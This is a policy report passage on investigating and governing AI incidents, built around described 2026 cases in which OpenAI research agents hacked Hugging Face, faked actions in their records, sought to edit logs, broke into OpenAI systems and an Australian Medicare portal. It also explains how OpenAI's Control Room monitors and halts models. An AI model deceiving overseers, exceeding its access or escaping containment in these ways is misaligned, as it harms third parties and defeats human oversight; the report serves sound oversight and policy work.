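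No public body had the job of investigating the Hugging Face breach the way the NTSB investigates a crash. Instead, OpenAI invited three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt from METR and Redwood Research, who worked at its offices for six days over three visits. Their 91-page analysis came out on 26 August, the same day as the company's account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

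The investigators and the company agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had deployed them internally;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated, and how;
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour, a question that OpenAI added.

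The questions left out much of what a public inquiry would examine, including the matters in which OpenAI's decisions were most important. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. The agents' unauthorised message boards in May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope.

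OpenAI gave the investigators generous access within these limits. It provided about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, with the agents' reasoning intact, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company.

The investigators also got more access by asking for it. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 records. The investigators revised their report substantially as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing, but nobody could have compelled it to hand over the rest.

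Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that made up about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had almost no evidence from before 6 July. OpenAI replaced the package service that the agents had compromised that day, which erased the messages they had left there, and the investigators saw only one agent's record from before then.

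The investigators could not rule out that the agents had altered the evidence. About 7 percent of the records contained at least one faked action, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the faked actions they found were small experiments. But the agents had also looked for ways to edit their records afterwards, and between 13 and 19 July the agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems, which might have let them do so.

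The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the attackers. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. A public investigator would probably want to repeat such an analysis with a model from a different company.

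OpenAI had the right to redact the report, and used it to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and to remove some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. While drafting, they also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They admit that this affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with subpoena power would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

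| Investigator or system | Basis | How it gets evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Act of Congress | Subpoenas, and specialists from the companies involved | Recipients can reject its recommendations |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Agreement between the FAA and NASA | Voluntary reports in exchange for protection | Cannot measure how common a mistake is |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Voluntary cooperation | One department could end its work |
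| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Agreement with the company | Whatever the company agreed to share | The company could limit the questions and remove information |

### Proposals for an AI investigator

GovAI proposes making independent investigation compulsory for "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing or internal use. Its brief shows why a duty to report is not enough. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation afterwards or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

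A legislature would need a workable test for "sufficiently serious". A test based on the amount of harm would miss cases like the Hugging Face breach, as California's reporting law did. A better test might be whether an agent got past a control that the developer relies on elsewhere. The compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July would have met that test, since an agent had gained administrator access to a service that many other agents used. The investigator, not the developer, should decide whether a case qualifies, because OpenAI's own staff misjudged the early signs. Like the NTSB, the investigator could have staff write short reports on routine cases and reserve full inquiries for a few.

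According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track misbehaviour by their agents systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations, and they would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which METR's staff could not do at OpenAI. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Even if the true number is several times higher, a small agency could handle the caseload.

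Before the events of 2026, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an independent public board to investigate significant AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and others, including members of the public, could report voluntarily. A bipartisan bill in Congress, announced in November 2026, would create a joint review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

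One board could reasonably cover both subjects, since many of the incidents of 2026 were break-ins and the same forensic specialists could examine the damage whether a person or an agent caused it. But a board staffed mainly by cyber specialists might explain how the agents got into Hugging Face much better than why they did it. Explaining why requires people who understand how training shapes a model's behaviour, and most of them work for the companies under investigation or depend on those companies for access.

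The party system offers a partial solution. After a breach like this one, the board could bring in specialists from OpenAI, Hugging Face and the creators of the test, but do the final analysis itself. OpenAI would contribute what it knew but could not choose the questions. The company would also need some protection for its trade secrets. Federal law already provides this in NTSB investigations. The NTSB can generally publish a company's trade secrets only when necessary to protect health and safety, and normally after hearing the company's objections.

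The board would also need rules on preserving evidence. In the Alaska Airlines case, the cockpit audio was lost, and the NTSB listed that loss among the safety problems it found. After an AI incident, a developer might have to copy the agents' records and messages before cleaning a compromised system, and keep the model in a form that investigators can run. Running a model that has broken out of one test environment is risky, so the board would need a very secure place to do it. A government laboratory could provide the machines without taking over the inquiry.

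Criminal investigations are a harder problem. Hugging Face went to the FBI because the breach looked like an ordinary crime, and at that point it might have been one. If police and prosecutors are already involved, a company's lawyers may tell engineers to say as little as possible. Congress could have the FBI lead in cases of deliberate misuse and the board lead in control incidents, but investigators may not know for days which kind of case they have. Until then, the FBI and the board would need a way to share the logs without giving prosecutors the engineers' interviews.

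### Whether recommendations are enough

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. By 7 March, the NTSB had found that helicopters on one route flew too close to planes using one of the runways, and it had issued two urgent recommendations. The Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. After a year-long investigation, the board issued a final report with 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

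Much of the dispute since then has been over a receiver called ADS-B In. It picks up the positions that many aircraft already broadcast through a system called ADS-B Out, and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. The NTSB wants the FAA to require it. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have warned the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

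The ROTOR Act, a Senate bill that would have made the equipment mandatory, fell one vote short in the House in February 2026, according to The Independent's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026). Opponents objected to the cost and called the system "emerging technology", AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations* reported. In a letter that month, the NTSB (2026) warned that the House committees' own bill, the ALERT Act, would leave out many of the agency's recommendations, including the one on ADS-B In.

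Persuasion then had some effect. In March, the committees' leaders published a revised bill, and the NTSB (2026) thanked them for accepting its technical help. But *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Congress was still in a standoff over the competing measures in late July, when Homendy urged it to act. In September, almost 20 months after the collision, the board rated the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable", and the FAA had still not agreed to require ADS-B In.

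The FAA may be right to hesitate over an NTSB recommendation, because it has to consider what new equipment would cost every aircraft owner, while the NTSB's task is to prevent the next accident. If the NTSB could impose its recommendations, it would have to weigh those costs itself and would become a second regulator, with the same reasons to defend its past decisions. Separating the roles at least makes the disagreement public, so voters can see which recommendations the FAA rejected, but a known danger can persist while the two agencies disagree.

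The delay could be worse for AI. In the 2025 fiscal year, 56 of the NTSB's 138 new recommendations went to federal agencies, many of which can turn advice into binding rules, and only 39 went to private companies. An American AI investigator created today would have no equivalent of the FAA, so many of its recommendations would go to the developers themselves. Some would probably comply, as Microsoft largely did, because a damaging public report can drive customers away. A developer in a close race with its competitors might decide not to, for fear of falling behind.

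Congress could strengthen the recommendations without giving the investigator any regulatory power. It could require developers to answer each one publicly within 90 days, as the Transportation Secretary must, and to explain any refusal. The investigator could also refer any immediate danger it found to whichever official holds the emergency power. Either step would put a company's refusal on record while there was still time to act.

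## The case for dividing the work among auditors, states and companies

An independent investigator and an emergency power held by one cabinet secretary are each useful only if a single public body does its job well. Some lawmakers and researchers would rather divide the work. Private auditors would inspect the companies, states would enforce the law alongside the federal government, developers would stop their own models, and hospitals, power grids and other likely targets would become harder to damage.

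Part of this plan appeared in June 2026 in the draft Great American AI Act, a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* about the draft, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office argued for a single national standard with several enforcers, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

### How licensed auditors would work

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that also contains the emergency power, provides for two kinds of audit. Every large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor once a year to check that it follows the plan. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

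But a company can faithfully follow a bad plan, so the biggest developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the plan and safeguards are good enough. This duty applies to developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and just over $5 billion in revenue, again over three years. The June draft would have applied it to every large developer.

Under the Act, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but deciding how much economic benefit justifies a small chance of mass death is closer to a political judgment. The Act leaves that judgment to a private firm, which uses methods that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security approved when granting its licence.

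An IVO can demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, including for models that the developer uses only internally. The developer may set security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO must disclose any significant limits in its report. Wijk and colleagues had to persuade OpenAI to run a wider search for records of the Hugging Face attack, whereas an IVO could insist on one. However, the developer has to provide material only on request, so an auditor who had never heard of the agents' message boards would not have known to ask about them.

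The IVO must report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after an incident.

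An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, which is too slow for an attack in progress. During the Hugging Face breach, an IVO that took all 72 hours could have sent the referral just as the attack ended. An IVO would be more useful in the months before an incident, when it could find a weak safeguard that the developer had stopped worrying about.

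The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* argues that this arrangement draws on the expertise and competitive incentives of private specialists, while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria. The government struggles to match industry salaries, which supports this argument. Private auditors could also try different methods, so one flawed test would not mislead everyone.

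The department would still need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have run the licensing. The July bill gives that job to the new Under Secretary and authorises no money for it, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

### When the company pays the auditor

The developer chooses its IVO and would presumably pay it. Only a few companies are likely to be big enough to need one, so an IVO that lost a single client could lose much of its income. The Act doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one.

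Under the Act, the developer and the auditor who does its yearly compliance audit cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The Act has no matching rule for IVOs, but it gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest. Applicants for an IVO license must show that they are independent of the AI industry. Licensed IVOs must disclose their sources of funding and check their own staff for conflicts, and the lead assessor must sign a statement that the IVO has no conflicts of interest.

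The threat of losing a licence may have more effect than these declarations. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO can therefore protect itself by putting its warnings in writing. Some might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

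The Act protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence". An IVO that met its legal obligations cannot be guilty of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, since one disaster could cost more than any small auditor could pay. But protection this broad removes a strong incentive for careful work and leaves discipline mainly to the Under Secretary, who may not want to admit having licensed a poor auditor.

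A yearly federal review offers a partial check on the Under Secretary. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are from the AI industry, and what discourages new firms from entering the market. The office could recommend changes but not revoke a licence.

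Unpaid auditors can feel pressure too. Wijk and colleagues, for example, worried about discouraging future invitations. A legal right of access would solve most of that problem for an IVO for as long as it kept the client. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. An auditor would find it harder to rely on philanthropy because it has to pay specialists whom the developers also want to hire.

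Congress could instead charge developers a fee and have the government assign the auditors. Auditors would then no longer compete to please clients, but an Under Secretary could send the harshest one to a company that had displeased the president. Assigning auditors by lottery would avoid both problems, if enough auditors were licensed.

### What states would gain and lose

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI before Congress did, and federal lawmakers borrowed from them. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the June draft expanded on the Illinois law's requirement for independent audits.

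Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports, the IVOs' assessments and their referrals of imminent dangers. States could also sue developers that broke the reporting and auditing rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day, and ask a court to order compliance. Sharing the reports with states would keep any one office from having exclusive information, so officials in several states would still know about an incident if the Commerce Department neglected it.

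If the US Attorney General sues over the same violations as a state, the state's case stops until the federal case ends, and no other state can start one. A state can resume its case only if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore sue first and proceed slowly, or perhaps settle for a small penalty.

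In exchange for this role in enforcement, states would lose much of their power to make rules. The Act's preemption clause, which overrides state law, bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. A court might read "new" to exempt existing laws, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set conditions for the AI their agencies buy. State investigations of OpenAI under ordinary consumer protection law could probably continue.

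Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that the same model runs in every state, and that a company trying to stop an attack should not have to write several different reports about it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan compares the joint enforcement to that of the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. The federal standard would also be stricter in some respects, since it counts any loss of control as an incident, whereas California's officials considered the Hugging Face breach too minor to require a report. But the existing state laws share one definition of an incident, so they conflict less now than they might if more states legislated.

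Opponents can point to gaps in the text. Preemption would apply from enactment because the Act doesn't delay it. The Under Secretary would then have up to 180 days to set up the federal reporting channel, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans. On the sponsors' reading, neither the states nor the federal government might be able to enforce a duty to report incidents for months. The IVO requirement would start later, a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity to take a client. An Under Secretary who never licensed one could postpone the requirement indefinitely, while states remained unable to create their own.

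The Act would also preempt state obligations on anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, even though it regulates only models above its computing threshold, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. No state could require incident reports about a model below the threshold, and the Act would not require them either.

The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, which the sponsors said would force Congress to "remain engaged". The July bill's preemption has no expiry date. Restoring the expiry date would help, as would keeping each state rule in force until the corresponding federal duty begins. Both changes would preserve a single national standard, but only once that standard was in place.

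### What only a developer can do in the first minutes

A developer can stop an agent running on its own machines faster than a state or an auditor can. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research models and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how OpenAI's Control Room works. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of a model in training. If they detect a problem, they can alert staff or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. An AI agent sends repeated requests to the company's servers to run the model as it works, and at the job's next request, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse if it doesn't. Stopping a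 job can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of rechecking them at every request. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it recovers. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, and the company is extending it to other research.

This would have helped in July, when OpenAI's responders had to stop the tests one after another. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring model triggers the stop. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first halt, so a faster switch would have saved little time unless the decision had also come sooner. Automatic pauses could shorten that delay if the monitoring models detect the danger. Cutting off a model also may not stop a program that its agents have already started on someone else's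 server.

A longer pause costs a developer more. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for staff to report safety problems, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

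Four days later, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them.

The September pause shows that a developer will sometimes stop valuable work without a government order. But OpenAI decided when it was safe to resume, and no American law required anyone outside the company to agree. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could have examined the repairs and reported on them to the government, but it could not have kept the training paused.

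During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like the national security case that Ortega proposes. OpenAI treats that as a distant aim, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

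A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass, the points on which competitors are most likely to disagree. Even OpenAI, a leading developer, does not present self-regulation as enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for governments to reinforce any collective action by changing companies' incentives and making monitoring easier.

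### Resilience outside the AI companies

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on nonproliferation, meaning restrictions that keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, and the capabilities will eventually spread beyond it. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable material, and other developers can match the best models within months. If restrictions can delay the spread by only a few months, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to use that time to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

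Kapoor and Narayanan take their main example from computer security. When internet worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, companies built safer browsers and operating systems, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download free automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan would extend such defenses to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

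In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They still favour a broad set of defences, including work to make models behave as intended. Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who want stronger controls, so their argument is compatible with licensed auditors.

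The Hugging Face breach supports much of this argument. Ordinary security practice could have protected the exposed credentials that the agents used, and Hugging Face expelled the agents without knowing whose they were. Safety filters blocked the company's analysis of the attack, which shows that restrictions meant for attackers can also hinder defenders.

The argument is less complete for control incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing mainly about misuse, and before the summer's escapes, since they referred to the executive order of June 2026 as a rumour. A well-defended hospital could keep agents out, but it could not discover why they had attacked or change how the developer trained them. Some harms, such as a pandemic, are also much harder to recover from than a stolen password. And although resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, hospitals and schools would have to pay for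 it without public money.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their approach needs many decision makers to "work harmoniously together", and that the US government is not known for doing this well. They suspect this is why unilateral action by the president looks so attractive.

### Whether the pieces would work together

Suppose that, one Friday night, agents escape from a developer's test and enter the network of a hospital chain. The FRONTIER Act would give the parties these deadlines:

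| Who acts | Deadline | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 24 hours after discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a law enforcement agency |
| Developer | 72 hours after having reason to believe that a critical safety incident occurred | Report to the Under Secretary |
| IVO | 72 hours after determining that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary |
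| IVO | Seven days after determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | Report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| State attorneys general | None | They may sue if the developer broke the rules |

The developer has to act first, because nobody else can halt the agents within minutes. If the developer fails to notice them, the hospital has to protect itself. The Act does not require the developer to warn the hospital, even after the developer realises what has happened. The police might pass on a warning, but the Act does not require them to.

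Nobody has the job of informing the public either. Incident reports are confidential, so the hospital, like Hugging Face, might make the first announcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. The developer might then give its own account, while state officials who had read its report might not know how much they could say. Patients could easily get three different answers when they needed to hear quickly whether their hospital was safe.

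The parties might also disagree about how serious the incident was. A developer that rejects its IVO's advice must describe its plans in writing and send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, but the Act sets no penalty for ignoring the advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules will largely determine how much the auditors' opinions matter. If the IVO believes the danger is imminent and the Secretary disagrees, the Secretary's view prevails. States can ask a court to enforce the Act's reporting and auditing duties, but the Act does not let them restrict the model.

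The authority to intervene is less divided than the number of participants suggests. The Commerce Department licenses the auditors, receives the reports and is the only body that can issue an emergency order. The Act mostly spreads knowledge, which makes it harder for the department to hide a mistake but does not provide a substitute if the department fails to act.

A small federal duty office could solve some of the coordination problems without taking over others' powers. It could keep a current list of contacts, warn likely victims and publish confirmed facts, leaving the developer to halt its models and the Secretary to decide whether to issue an order. But the office would be the first to hear about most incidents, so Congress would have to require it to promptly share what it learned with the states and the auditors.

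## The case for public safety institutes and agreements between governments

A duty office in Washington could warn an American hospital, but an escaped agent can just as easily enter a computer in another country. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. Australia had no control over the machines the agent ran on, and OpenAI's warning arrived 84 days later.

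Some researchers want governments to prepare together through their AI safety and security institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and advise governments. Britain's AISI is one, and several institutes already run joint tests through an international network. These researchers think the institutes should become the public authorities for an AI crisis and work under agreements that governments draft in advance.

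### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a London policy institute. They consider binding international rules on frontier AI nearly impossible today. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has little reason to accept limits from abroad. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. A crisis could briefly change both positions by making inaction worse than cooperation, so the agreements would have to be ready beforehand.

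One proposal for drafting an AI treaty before a crisis takes as its precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A full draft of the amendment had existed for years before it became politically possible to adopt it. For AI, governments would first agree on the main obligations, a shared vocabulary and a general way of checking compliance. The rest would be written as modules, so that governments could choose the ones that suited a particular crisis, such as a financial collapse or a biological attack. They would leave questions about who pays and how much sovereignty each state gives up until formal adoption. That makes the treaty easier to draft, but those questions are also the most likely to delay it during a crisis.

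The drafts would include red lines, which are agreed descriptions of unacceptable risks. Crossing a red line would start a prepared procedure. For example, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, governments would begin reporting the threat to one another. Some procedures need no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to a market shock caused by AI.

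Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the institutes formal crisis roles, and the money to perform them, because the institutes' agreements with developers provide access that other public bodies lack. Specialists from allied institutes would form rapid-response teams to diagnose a failure and help contain it, much as medical experts from several countries do during an outbreak. The proposal also includes direct lines between political leaders, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

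The evidence comes mainly from three past crises. During the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act together, and stricter international banking rules followed. In 2017, the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and locked files in British hospitals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but it had the technical credibility to coordinate the response. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and governments mostly acted alone.

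Three cases chosen for their variety cannot prove that preparation led to the better outcomes. They also give some reason to doubt that responses to AI incidents will go as well as the better cases did. Wilkinson and colleagues find that cooperation is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers alike, and an American agent breaking into an Australian website would not affect them all equally.

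### Who judges the danger and who acts on it

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "concentrating legitimate technical authority", because a trusted expert body can get past bottlenecks in an emergency. This is compatible with dispersing political power if the experts only judge the danger. An institute could be the leading authority on what a model can do without having the power to restrict it. Wilkinson and colleagues leave action to governments, which would prepare contingency powers to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions. They want courts, public scrutiny and strict transparency rules to limit those powers. If an institute establishes the facts, a minister issues the order and a judge reviews it, none of them controls the whole response.

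However, Wilkinson and colleagues also want the contingency powers to start automatically under conditions set in advance. If one of those conditions is a finding by an institute, the institute effectively decides when an emergency begins. Even without an automatic trigger, an institute's exclusive access to information would make its findings hard to dispute.

If the international network's institutes in London, Tokyo and Ottawa could all test the same model, no single government could easily bury or exaggerate a finding. Public bodies would then hold technical authority, but it would be spread across several countries. Developers would have to give every institute access, which they might resist. Outside experts would still matter. During the WannaCry attack, an independent researcher stopped the malware from spreading by buying a web domain.

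### When an incident needs an international response

Linked institutes need a common rule for deciding which incidents to pass on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that assessors apply in order. The result is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they only need to share information or help a country that lacks capacity, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

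Three kinds of event automatically trigger escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: AI assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the international health rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. Most other incidents are escalated only if the harm reaches Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on their scale and containing it requires international coordination.

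Suppose an American developer updates a model that hospitals in Portugal, Ireland and Chile use to order medicines. The hospitals' AI agents start wrongly cancelling orders as duplicates. On Monday, Portuguese officials know only that one Lisbon hospital has postponed some treatments. By Friday, 40 hospitals in the three countries have run short of medicines, and several patients have died.

| Criterion | Monday | Friday |
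|---|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does a legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses? | No | No |
| 3. Is it an event that goes straight to escalation? | No, the developer still controls the model | No |
| 4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? | None that officials know of | Yes, so they assess all 40 hospitals together |
| 5. What harm has occurred, and how severe is it? | Delayed treatment, below Level 4 | Deaths, which the assessors rate at Level 4 |
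| 6. Does containing it require international coordination? | Apparently not | Yes, the developer and the hospitals are in four countries |
| 7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No | Not clearly |
| 8. Has a narrow escape revealed a failure that could affect others? | Yes, if officials know that foreign hospitals use the model | The case has already met the test for escalation |
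| **Result** | Alert, or discard if officials do not know | Escalate |

Criterion 4 matters a lot here because the harm at each hospital might fall below Level 4 on its own. If the agents had stopped the developer from withdrawing the update, criterion 3 would have required escalation on Monday. As it is, whether the case is escalated on Monday depends on who else uses the model, which perhaps only the developer knows. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of problem "detection asymmetry", meaning that developers see most of the early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them.

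Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten cases, classifying five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

Slow and widespread harms were harder to classify. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Because that harm is continuous and worldwide, it would trigger the cross-border criteria either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal increases instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Their test was small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some cases differently.

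### The Medicare breach in Australia

The agent that reached Australia, an internal OpenAI model without the usual public safeguards, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

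OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review old training and testing runs. It waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw it the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

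Kobie (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A formal crisis role for the AI Safety Institute might have shortened the nine days that the information took to move through the government, but it would not have shortened the 84 days before that.

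Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the breach would probably have merited at least an alert, since other agents might have exploited the same flaw. It would have gone straight to escalation if breaking into a foreign government's website counts as a loss of developer control. But only OpenAI could have applied the criteria in August, because nobody else knew about the breach.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with five other bodies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and released them without the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the government has since published, found that the government had good procedures for responding to malicious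 hacking, but they did not suit a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider the wider policy questions early.

Before the breach became known, policy specialists Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors had warned in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that Australia might fall back on its cyber crisis plans. Their concern was AI incidents outside the official definition of a cyber incident, such as a model coaching someone through making a biological weapon. The Medicare breach fitted that definition reasonably well, but the cyber procedures still had trouble with it. This somewhat strengthens their case for a separate AI crisis plan.

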